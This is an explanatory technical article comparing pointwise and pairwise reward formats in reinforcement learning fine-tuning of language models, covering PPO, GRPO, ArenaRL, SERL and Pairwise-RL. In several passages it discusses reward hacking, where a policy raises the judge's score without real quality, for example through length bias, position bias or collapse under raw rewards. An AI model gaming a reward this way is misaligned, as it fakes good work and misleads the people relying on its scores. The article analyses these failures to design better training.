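# Pointwise and pairwise rewards in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: which yields the better policy

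## From a judgement to a reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes how a language model responds by rewarding some of its responses more than others. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It is most useful where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, as with a summary, a poem or a piece of advice. In those cases a judge, usually a second model, evaluates the responses. The reward is pointwise if the judge scores each response by itself, and pairwise if the judge compares responses and scores each one according to which others it beat. Researchers disagree about which of the two trains the better model.

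### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for producing responses to prompts. In each round of training, the policy receives a batch of prompts and samples one or more responses, called rollouts, to each. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. The judge evaluates the rollouts, and ordinary code turns its judgements into rewards, one number per rollout. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

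Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the adjustment as a direction multiplied by a signed number. The direction is the one in which the weights must move to make the sampled response more likely, and the number represents how good the response was. The adjustment makes the response more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In most current methods this number is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. Subtracting this baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

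The judge measures quality imperfectly, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may drift towards text that scores well for reasons other than quality. Most set-ups therefore penalise the policy for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they assign the same probabilities. The optimiser estimates the divergence by averaging, over responses sampled from the policy, the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model.

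### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which lets an optimiser take several steps on the same batch of rollouts without moving the policy too far. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε at 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring results so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same objective with no clipping or penalty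 averaged −0.39. To obtain advantages, PPO trains another network, the value function, which uses the text so far to predict the remaining reward. The advantage is roughly the reward the response received minus that prediction. For language models, the value function is typically about as large as the policy, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward at each token.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, does away with the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, replaces the prediction with the average reward of the group. If the judge gives the G rollouts for one prompt the rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

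A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. When the reward covers the whole response, every token in it receives the same advantage. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04; many later implementations set it to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). GRPO complicates the choice of format, because it compares responses even when the judge does not. The judge may score each response in isolation, yet the advantage still depends on how the rest of the group did. Under GRPO, then, the dispute is over whether comparing earlier, at the judge, adds anything to the comparison that the optimiser makes anyway.

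Best-of-n involves no training. The policy samples n responses to a prompt, the judge evaluates them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Two rewards that pick the same winner therefore produce the same output, however much they differ on the other responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a judge which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. It also shows that training with such a judge can produce a worse policy than training with a less accurate one. A finding about best-of-n therefore needs separate evidence before it is applied to PPO or GRPO.

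### Three places where the format enters

"Pointwise" and "pairwise" can describe the labels people give, how a judge reads and learns from responses, or the reward the optimiser receives. These three choices are largely independent, and much confusion comes from inferring one from another.

Annotators can rate a response on a scale or compare it with others. OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

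To learn from comparisons, developers usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assigns each item a score r and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. To build a reward model on this basis, developers take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a single number. For every labelled pair they compute both scores and minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. This loss requires two responses, but the finished model requires only one: it takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. A Bradley-Terry reward model thus learns from pairs and emits pointwise scores. InstructGPT's judge was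 of this kind, so PPO received an ordinary pointwise reward even though every label behind it was a comparison.

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes nothing, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. OpenAI set the overall level by shifting the scores until human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but that does not make a score of 2 mean the same thing on every prompt. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives this poor calibration across prompts as a main reason for moving to pairwise rewards. The harm should depend on the optimiser, because GRPO removes any constant that belongs to the prompt when it subtracts the group mean, whereas in PPO the value function has to learn it.

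A judge can also read both responses at once and pick the better one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish pointwise from pairwise judges by whether the model scores one response or chooses between two. Either kind can be generative, meaning that it writes a verdict, often with reasons, and code extracts the result. For *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), developers of production chat models trained one judge of each kind, both from Llama 3.1 70B and on the same preference data. They call the first judge pointwise but trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, class as a pairwise loss. Both labels are correct because the judge scores one response at a time but learned from pairs. Lee and colleagues also cite methods that convert numerical labels, such as ratings by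 GPT-4, into pairs before training the judge. The results they collect are mixed. Training on pairs helped in one study of mathematical reasoning, but neither kind of training was consistently better on Atari games.

Which format trains the better policy is a question about the reward the optimiser receives. The optimiser needs a number, so a verdict such as "the first response is better" must first be converted into one. One conversion uses the response's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins within its group. Another, which Xu and colleagues use, takes the probability that the response beats a reference answer, in their case a ground-truth answer to the prompt. Neither conversion strictly requires a pairwise judge, since code can compare two pointwise scores and pick the higher one. A judge trained on pairs can also supply pointwise rewards. In image generation, *Think Before You Score*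 (2026) combines pairwise supervision for the judge with pointwise rewards for the policy.

### One group in both formats

Suppose the policy has produced four responses to a prompt and a pointwise judge has scored them. The same scores can be converted to pairwise rewards. In each of the six possible comparisons, the response with the higher score wins, and each response's reward is its number of wins divided by three.

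| Response | Score | Comparisons won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| B | 0.84 | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |
| C | 0.83 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.82 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Both columns rank the responses in the same order but space them differently. A's score is well above the other three, which are nearly equal. The win rates are evenly spaced, and the gap between B and D grows from 0.02 to two thirds. The larger gap makes a real difference clearer if the judge can reliably tell B and D apart, but if the 0.02 is noise, the win rate has magnified it.

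The win rates also don't show how high the scores in the group were overall. Scores of 0.15, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 would produce the same four win rates, even though all four are low. Without ties, the win rates in a group always average one half.

The win rates are evenly spaced because each comparison counts as a full win or a full loss. Other pairwise rewards can keep more of the original spacing. If the four numbers were Bradley-Terry scores and the reward were a response's average probability of winning, A would receive about 0.53 and the other three about 0.49 each.

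### What else changes with the format

In the table, the judge stays fixed and only the reward changes. Few experiments isolate the reward this way. Six other things tend to change along with the format, and any one of them alone could make the resulting policy better or worse.

- The judge model. A pairwise judge is usually a different model from the pointwise one, and may simply be more accurate. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a project on generating driving scenes, both judges used the same frozen image encoder, yet the pairwise judge predicted 95 per cent of held-out preferences correctly and the pointwise judge 91 per cent. A better generator after training could owe its improvement to those four points.

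- What the judge sees. Two responses side by side can expose a difference that neither shows alone. They also bring in order effects: *Think Before You Score* reports that verdicts often flipped when the two candidates swapped places, particularly with smaller judges. Comparative scores can shift as well when the set of candidates changes, a problem that *IRPM* (2026) raises.

- The presence of a reference answer. The judge that Xu and colleagues built reads a ground-truth answer next to each rollout, and a good answer is useful evidence in itself. A pointwise judge could read it too, so a fair test would supply it to both. Under PPO the reference answer also unsettles the value function, because the policy cannot see the answer while it writes. Xu and colleagues tried value functions with and without access to it, which adds one more difference from standard PPO.

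- The number of judge calls. Scoring a group of 8 takes 8 calls. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and for a group of 64 the three figures are 64, 2,016 and 4,032. Cheaper schedules of comparisons exist, but extra calls can improve a reward whatever its format. Xu and colleagues average two calls per reward, one in each order, and remark that this reduces variance much as an ensemble of models would. A pointwise baseline with a single call per response lacks that benefit.

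- The scale and normalisation of the reward. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, while win rates and win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. In PPO the KL penalty comes off the reward, so the same β restrains the policy more tightly when rewards span a narrower range. GRPO rescales each group's rewards before using them, which affects the two formats differently.

- The format of the final evaluation. OpenAI's main measure for InstructGPT was how often labellers preferred its outputs to those of a baseline model, which is a win rate, although labellers also rated single responses from 1 to 7. If a study measures quality only by win rate, the policy trained on comparisons has the advantage of a test in its own format. For *CharacterFlywheel*, where pointwise scores guided the training, the developers computed win rates with both of their judges, partly as a guard against reward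 hacking, in which the training reward rises and the quality behind it does not.

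## The case for ranking responses within a group

A judge that scores holiday plans or market reports one at a time has no fixed points on its scale, and the differences that matter in training are the small ones between responses to the same prompt. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states the premise that both people and language models find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to rate one out of ten, and do so more reliably. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about what happens to pointwise scores as training goes on.

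### Discriminative collapse

ArenaRL, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, is a method for training agents, which are language models that take several steps and call tools, such as a map search, before they answer. Early in training, an agent's rollouts for one prompt vary a lot, and even a crude judge can sort them. As the policy improves, the rollouts become uniformly decent and more alike, so their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

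The judge's errors do not shrink along with the differences between scores. Its score for the same response varies between readings because it samples its words at random, and irrelevant features such as length also affect the score. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies the remaining differences, including those caused by errors. Zhang and colleagues call this discriminative collapse and expect it to stall training or even make the policy worse.

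For one example query, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score every rollout in the group once, and the standard deviation across rollouts was about 0.03. When the judge scored the same rollouts many times, each rollout's score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues describe the ratio of the first figure to the second as too low for optimisation.

The ratio slightly understates the problem, because the 0.03 already includes noise. If the noise is independent of quality, the variances add, so the real differences have a standard deviation of √(0.03² − 0.02²), or about 0.022. With normal distributions, one round of scoring would put roughly 23 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. A pairwise judge is worth using only if its error rate is lower than that. Scoring each rollout four times and averaging would take less compute than pairwise judging, and it would halve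 the noise and reduce the error rate to about 13 per cent. The ArenaRL experiments don't include this baseline.

One query cannot show how common the problem is, or that it grows during training. *RankBuffer* (2026), a later ranking method, provides some evidence that it grows. At step 191 of a 200-step run, its pointwise baselines often produced clustered advantages.

Tongyi's announcement of ArenaRL called relative ranking inherently more robust to noise. Ranks cannot bunch together as scores can, but spacing rollouts evenly does not correct errors in their order. The case for ranking therefore depends on whether a judge orders similar rollouts more accurately when it compares them directly than when it scores each one separately.

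### How ArenaRL turns comparisons into rewards

ArenaRL's judge reads the prompt, two rollouts and a list of criteria. For travel planning, it scores each rollout from 0 to 10 on three aspects of the process (breadth, relevance and detail) and four aspects of the answer (relevance, feasibility, detail and clarity). It averages each set of scores, then combines the averages into one total per rollout. A "comparison" in ArenaRL is a pair of scores assigned with both rollouts in view, and the rollout with the higher total wins.

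To counter order effects, ArenaRL has the judge score every pair twice, with the order swapped, and adds the two sets of scores. Each rollout appears first once, so any constant bonus for the first position cancels out.

The next step is to choose which pairs to compare. Zhang and colleagues tried five schedules.

- Round-robin compares every pair and ranks rollouts by win rate. They treat it as the gold standard, but too expensive for routine use.
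- Reference-based ranking makes one rollout the anchor. The policy produces it by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares each of the other rollouts with the anchor only, and the marks from those comparisons set the order. Two ordinary rollouts never meet, so small differences between them can go unnoticed.
- Seeded single elimination begins with that same reference-based ranking and uses it to draw up a knockout bracket, pairing the highest seed with the lowest. Rollouts that survive longer rank higher, and average marks separate those that go out in the same round. The seeding is meant to keep two strong rollouts from meeting early.
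- Double elimination drops a rollout only after two defeats, but starts from a random draw.
- The Swiss system, familiar from chess, eliminates nobody. In each round it pairs rollouts with the same record of wins and losses, and it breaks ties by how many wins a rollout's opponents collected.

Whatever the schedule, the result is a ranking from 0 (best) to N − 1 (worst), where N is the group size. The reward is

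r_i = 1 − rank_i / (N − 1),

so the best rollout gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the rest fall at equal steps between them. ArenaRL then normalises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does. With eight rollouts, the advantages always run from about +1.53 to −1.53, whether the group contains a triumph and a disaster or eight nearly identical plans.

Zhang and colleagues compared the schedules on Open-Travel, a benchmark they built with the Chinese mapping service Amap. Its 250 test queries cover five subtasks: multi-stop routes, searches for nearby places, transport comparisons, one-day trips and multi-day trips. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on 2,600 examples. The score is the policy's win rate, excluding ties, against plans that strong proprietary models had written in advance.

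| Schedule | Comparisons for a group of 8 | Win rate on Open-Travel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based ranking | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues adopted seeded elimination because it came within half a point of round-robin with half the comparisons, and at a group size of 16 it needs only a quarter as many (30 against 120). The evidence that it beats the other schedules with few comparisons is weaker than it looks in the table, because nearly all of the variation comes from one subtask, the search for nearby places, which has 50 test queries. On that subtask, seeded elimination won 69.9 per cent and reference-based ranking 41.3. Across the other four subtasks, the five schedules average between 23.2 and 24.6 per cent, and seeded elimination is the lowest.

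### ArenaRL against pointwise GRPO

The main experiments compared ArenaRL with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Both baselines used pointwise scores from the same judge model, Qwen3-Max. Besides Open-Travel, the experiments used Open-DeepResearch, a set of 100 queries that call for web research and a written report, and three public writing benchmarks, on which a language model rates each text. The writing score is the average across those three benchmarks.

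| Policy | Open-Travel, win rate (%) | Open-DeepResearch, win rate (%) | Open-DeepResearch, valid answers (%) | Writing, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.17 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.60 |
| GSPO, pointwise | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 73.03 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.30 |

Seeded elimination scores 41.8 on Open-Travel here and 32.5 in the comparison of schedules because Zhang and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prompt in the main travel experiment and 8 in the comparison. Performance rose steadily with group size, from 20.8 with 2 rollouts to 41.8 with 16. On one-day trips, increasing the group from 8 to 16 raised the win rate from 34.9 to 58.0. The score of 32.5 with 8 rollouts is still twice what pointwise GRPO achieved.

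The result for groups of two helps separate the judge's contribution from that of evenly spaced ranks. With two rollouts, GRPO's normalisation turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1. Ranking produces the same two numbers, so its even spacing adds nothing. ArenaRL still gained 4.4 points over its starting model, and any part of that gain due to ArenaRL's method must come from how well the judge ordered the pair. However, there is no pointwise run at that group size to compare it with, and 4.4 points is not a large gain on 250 queries.

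On Open-DeepResearch, the win rates cover only the queries for which a policy produced a valid answer. Research rollouts are long, and many overflowed the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, before the agent reached an answer. GRPO's win rate of 25.2 is therefore based on 17 reports, and ArenaRL's 64.3 on 99. Counting every missing report as a loss would put ArenaRL at about 64, the starting model at about 5 and GRPO at about 4. By that measure, pointwise training made the model slightly worse, and ArenaRL's practical lead is larger than the table shows.

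Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with ArenaRL from Qwen3-8B without the supervised stage. Its win rate on the search for nearby places rose from 0 to 71 per cent in 160 steps. On Amap's own business data, ArenaRL raised the company's main measure for open-ended planning from 69 to 80 per cent. Neither test compared ArenaRL with pointwise rewards, so the results show that ranking can train a useful agent, but not whether pointwise scoring would have done as well.

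### Other differences between the runs

The comparison changed both the format of the reward and the material the judge read. ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the answer, although a pointwise judge could have read all of it. The reasoning and tool calls made up 60 per cent of the total mark in travel planning, 50 per cent in research and 40 per cent in writing.

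This difference could explain much of the gap in valid answers. The criteria for the research process include varied, non-redundant searches and no repeated steps. A policy that learns to meet them makes fewer wasteful calls, fills less of its context window and is more likely to finish its report. GRPO's judge could not reward this efficiency because it was not given the searches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to pointwise scoring itself, which they say misses fine-grained improvements and encourages a bias towards length. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

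The final evaluation rewarded the same qualities. Its judges also read the full rollout, and three of the seven criteria for Open-DeepResearch concern the process. If the extra information explained all of ArenaRL's advantage over GRPO, the gap should be much smaller on the four criteria that concern only the report, but it is only a little smaller. ArenaRL averages about 58 per cent on those four and GRPO about 21, compared with about 73 and 30 on the three process criteria. But better research tends to produce better reports, so this is weak evidence for the format.

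*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ArenaRL by an overlapping team, tests this more directly. On Open-Travel, pointwise GRPO again scored 16.4, ArenaRL scored 35.9, and Pref-GRPO, a pairwise method whose judge saw only the answers, scored 32.2. Comparing answers alone therefore recovered most of the gain. The remaining 3.7 points are hard to interpret because ArenaRL skipped the supervised stage in this experiment and the other methods did not. Pref-GRPO also compared every pair, which took 960 judge calls, compared with 128 for pointwise GRPO. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that access to the agent's process accounts for the whole gain on travel planning.

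Most of ArenaRL's advantage on this benchmark does not depend on comparing ordinary rollouts with each other. Reference-based ranking, which compares each one only with a reference rollout, reached 27.8, about 70% of the way from GRPO's 16.4 to round-robin's 32.9. That much of the advantage needs a judge that reads the process, sees a second rollout for comparison, and passes on a ranking instead of raw scores, though it is unclear which of these matters most.

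The pointwise baseline is also a concern, because GRPO finished Open-Travel exactly where it started, at 16.4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that discriminative collapse sets in once a policy has become good and its rollouts have converged. A policy that loses five contests in six has plenty of room to improve, so on their account it should have made early progress and then plateaued. Supervised fine-tuning may already have made the rollouts too similar for the judge to tell apart, or the baseline may have had a poor prompt or poor settings. In either case, the figure of 41.8 against 16.4 compares ranking with a pointwise run that learned nothing measurable, and gives little evidence of how ranking would fare against one that worked.

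Pointwise GRPO works well in *RankBuffer*, which trained Qwen3-8B with each format for the same number of steps, using the same judge and written criteria. Averaged over four benchmarks of writing and general instructions, the untrained policy scored 35.0, pointwise GRPO 53.1 and the ranking method 57.3. Pointwise scoring produced about four fifths of the improvement that ranking did. Ranking led on all four benchmarks, although the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final tests. Ranking looks better in this experiment too, but by a far smaller margin than in ArenaRL. However, *RankBuffer* does not use ArenaRL's schedule. It places each new rollout among stored earlier responses, then ranks the rollouts that land in the same slot.

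Later papers have rebuilt ArenaRL's all-pairs comparison as a baseline. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses it to isolate the effect of replacing independent scores with comparisons, and *MatrixReward* (2026) gives it the same rollout budget as pointwise GRPO. These designs come much closer to the experiment that ArenaRL did not run.

Pairwise evaluation may also have inflated ArenaRL's results. On the travel and research benchmarks, judges used a prompt much like the training prompt to compare each policy's output with a prepared one. The reported figures average two evaluators: Qwen3-Max, which was also the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from a different developer. On the writing tests, where the evaluator scored each text individually, GRPO improved on its starting model by 1.4 points and ArenaRL by 8.1, so ArenaRL's lead does not depend on pairwise evaluation. However, ArenaRL's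 training judge had the advantage of reading the policy's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues checked the automatic evaluators against human judgments on both agent benchmarks. The two agreed 73.9 per cent of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that ArenaRL had not simply learned the preferences of its training judge. The figure supports the evaluators in general, but ruling out that concern would require a breakdown of the disagreements, which could be random or could favour ArenaRL. A direct count of how often people preferred ArenaRL's plans to GRPO's would have settled the question more simply.

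### SERL: a model that compares its own responses

ArenaRL relies on a judge much stronger than the policy. In SERL (self-examining reinforcement learning), a single model writes the responses, compares them and learns from the results. If comparison is easier than scoring, it should help most in settings like SERL, where the judge is no more capable than the policy.

For each prompt, the model samples four responses and judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, which gives 24 verdicts. Ou and colleagues base each response's reward on its win rate, an approach they take from the Copeland method for counting votes. To discourage long-windedness, they count a win only if the two responses are within about 20 per cent of each other in length, and they give a shorter winner a larger reward than a longer one.

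Once the responses are ranked by win rate, each verdict also gets a reward of +1 if it agrees with the ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. During training the average reward for verdicts rose from 0.45 to about 0.6, which corresponds to 80 per cent agreement. But this reward measures consistency, so a judge with a steady bias can still score well.

A few dozen training steps raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed model. The win rate rose from 52.37 to 59.90 per cent with a correction for answer length, and from 55.07 to 69.88 per cent without it.

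Ou and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, but none of these tests replaced the pairwise reward with a pointwise one. The tests do show how much the comparisons depend on their safeguards. Without position swapping, the judge came to prefer the second response, and the AlpacaEval result fell to 54.01, losing most of the gain. Without the reward for consistent judging, it fell to 54.50. Without length control, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few rounds.

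The closest comparison with pointwise rewards involves two earlier methods, Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, in which a model scores its own responses one at a time. Code then turns the scores into preferred and rejected pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without computing a reward for each response. SERL outperformed both methods on AlpacaEval, where they reached 51.29 and 54.73, and GPT-4o, acting as evaluator, preferred SERL to each of them in summarisation and story writing. But the methods differed from SERL in optimiser as well as reward format. Ou and colleagues also removed the supervised stage that both methods normally begin with, to exclude outside data, and this may have weakened them.

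Like SERL, the Online-DPO baseline used the model's own pairwise verdicts, but with a different optimiser. It scored 54.07 on AlpacaEval, more than five points below SERL and slightly below the pointwise Meta-Rewarding. In story writing, it was about even with SERL. The extended version, *SERL* (2025), reports that SERL won 31 of 300 contests against Online-DPO, lost 28 and tied 241. Because two methods that share pairwise self-judgement compared so unevenly across tasks, pairwise comparison alone cannot explain SERL's lead over the pointwise methods.

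## The case for comparing each response with a reference answer

When rollouts in a group are compared with each other, their win rates average one half, however good the rollouts are. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare each rollout with a reference answer chosen in advance, and use the probability that the rollout is better as its reward. This reward can rise as the policy improves, and it needs only one comparison per rollout. It also suits PPO, which may sample a single response per prompt and so have no group to rank.

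### How Pairwise-RL works

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance call their version of this idea Pairwise-RL. Their judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the rollout and the reference answer, and predicts "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than the other. They use the probability it gives to the word as the verdict, without having it write any reasoning. They trained it on 261,760 human comparisons, with every pair in both orders, and added a small penalty for giving inconsistent probabilities when the order changed.

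Some preference for one position survives this training, so the judge also answers twice during reinforcement learning. If y is the rollout and y* the reference, the reward is

p(y beats y*) = ½ [p("yes" to "is y better than y*?") + p("no" to "is y* better than y?")].

A rollout identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, because any leaning towards "yes" raises one term and lowers the other equally.

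To produce the reference, which they call the "ground truth", Xu and colleagues sample n responses from the supervised fine-tuned model that training starts from and keep the one that a pointwise reward model scores highest. No person writes or checks this answer. They considered human-written answers ideal but too costly to collect for every training prompt. Pairwise-RL therefore still depends on a pointwise reward model to choose its references.

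The value function could take the reference as input, even though the policy cannot see it. Xu and colleagues worry that it would then evaluate a different situation from the one the policy faces. In principle this should do little harm, because the reference does not depend on the policy's output, so a baseline that uses it leaves the average update unchanged.

The other option is to train the value function without the reference, on scores from a pointwise model. Xu and colleagues trained that model to imitate the pairwise judge, so that the difference between its scores for y and y* matched the judge's output. In tests on a smaller policy, the value function that was given the reference did better on five of six skills, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8). Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the imitation, because the pointwise model had to score each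 text separately, while the judge compared the two side by side. They could have tested this explanation by training a value function without the reference on the judge's own probabilities.

### Why the reward levels off

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is σ(d), where d is the rollout's score minus the reference's. If the judge answers yes or no, d is the difference between its logits for the two words. The reward rises by 0.23 when a rollout goes from level with the reference to one point ahead, but by only 0.01 when it goes from four points ahead to five.

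Xu and colleagues expect this to reduce reward hacking. With raw scores, every extra point adds the same reward, so the policy can keep gaining reward on prompts where it already far outscores the reference, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the judge. The sigmoid gives those prompts little weight and concentrates training on prompts where the rollout and reference have similar scores. They also prove that shrinking very large advantages lowers an upper bound on how far one update can move the policy on those samples.

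The curve is just as flat at the other end. A policy four points behind its reference gains less than 0.03 by catching up one point, so a reference much better than the policy gives it little to learn from.

This argument applies to PPO much more than to GRPO. Suppose three rollouts score 4, 4.5 and 5 points above the reference. Their rewards are almost equal, at 0.982, 0.989 and 0.993, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation and produces advantages of about −1.3, +0.2 and +1.1. The raw scores would give −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so normalising within the group undoes most of the levelling off.

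### The 70-billion-parameter comparison

Xu and colleagues trained an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, once with standard PPO and once with Pairwise-RL. On ByteDance's internal evaluation, PPO scored 50.9 overall and Pairwise-RL scored 52.3. The largest gains were in basic language tasks (45.2 to 48.2), long texts (70.6 to 73.1) and reasoning (48.7 to 51.1), while science and mathematics fell from 59.2 to 58.8. Results on public benchmarks were mixed.

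| Benchmark | PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

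The average gain is about one point. These benchmarks check answers instead of counting wins, so a match between the training and test formats cannot explain the gain.

More accurate judging might explain the gains from pairwise rewards. On test pairs like those in its training data, the pairwise judge agreed with people 69.5 per cent of the time and the pointwise judge 65.8 per cent. On unfamiliar prompts, the pairwise judge scored 74.4 per cent and the pointwise judge 70.9, and on the public RewardBench the two were about level. Averaging over both orders of the two responses accounts for only part of the lead, since the pairwise judge still scored about 68.3 per cent on the familiar pairs with either order alone. Xu and colleagues credit more accurate judging for the gains in instruction following and language tasks.

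The paper credits the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but it infers this from the final scores and does not plot reward against quality during training. The researchers chose a very light KL penalty (β = 0.001) because they found the pairwise judge robust enough to allow it. If the PPO baseline used the same value, it had little protection against hacking, and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

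Pairwise-RL therefore differs from the baseline in the type of judge, the judge's accuracy, the extra answer given to the judge and the input to the value function. Xu and colleagues give the formula for a simpler alternative, which applies the sigmoid to the difference between scores from a pointwise reward model. They report no training run with it, but other researchers have tried it.

### Keeping the pointwise judge

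An early version left out the sigmoid. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with the ordinary reward model, and subtracted the mean of those scores from each rollout's score during PPO. Subtracting that mean would change nothing under GRPO, which already subtracts the group mean.

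The size of the improvement depended on the evaluator. On Anthropic's dialogue data, UltraRM, a reward model that scores responses singly, rated the new policy above standard PPO on 54.4 per cent of prompts. PairRM, which compares two responses directly, did so on 77.2 per cent. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations, a second pair of policies trained from Mistral 7B scored 6.90 and 6.88. Shen and colleagues also replaced PPO's usual reward scaling with their own, so subtraction was not the only change.

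Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added the sigmoid in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their reward, Preference As Reward (PAR), is σ(rollout's score − reference's score), averaged over up to ten references from the starting model. The same pointwise reward model supplies every score, so PAR cannot benefit from a more accurate judge or from evaluating two texts together. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data and compared PAR with other ways of transforming the score. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0.

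| Reward given to PPO | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of score minus a high reference score | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to 0–1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 uses no reference, yet it achieved most of PAR's improvement, so bounding the reward seems to matter more than comparing it with a reference. The reference still helps, though, because PAR with even one reference did much better than a sigmoid applied to the raw score. Subtracting a reference score puts the policy's initial rewards near the steepest part of the sigmoid. One reference was enough for PAR, but in Shen and colleagues' helpfulness tests, their method's lead over PPO grew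 from 3 points with one baseline response to 18 with five.

The raw-score result of 0.1 per cent comes from a policy that had collapsed, so PAR's advantage in the table is much larger than a developer who stops training at the right time would see. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

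They also found that the reward model's implied win probability tracked an outside evaluator's verdicts up to about 0.8 but became unreliable above that. This supports using a reward that flattens. However, the sigmoid still has almost two thirds of its maximum slope at 0.8, so it slows the policy's progress into the unreliable region but does not stop it.

PAR made less difference under GRPO, as GRPO's normalisation of rewards would suggest. With Llama 3.1 8B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell to 0.52 by the end of training and PAR's to 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, the raw-score policy finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81 for PAR. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit under PPO to steadier training of the value function, which GRPO does not have.

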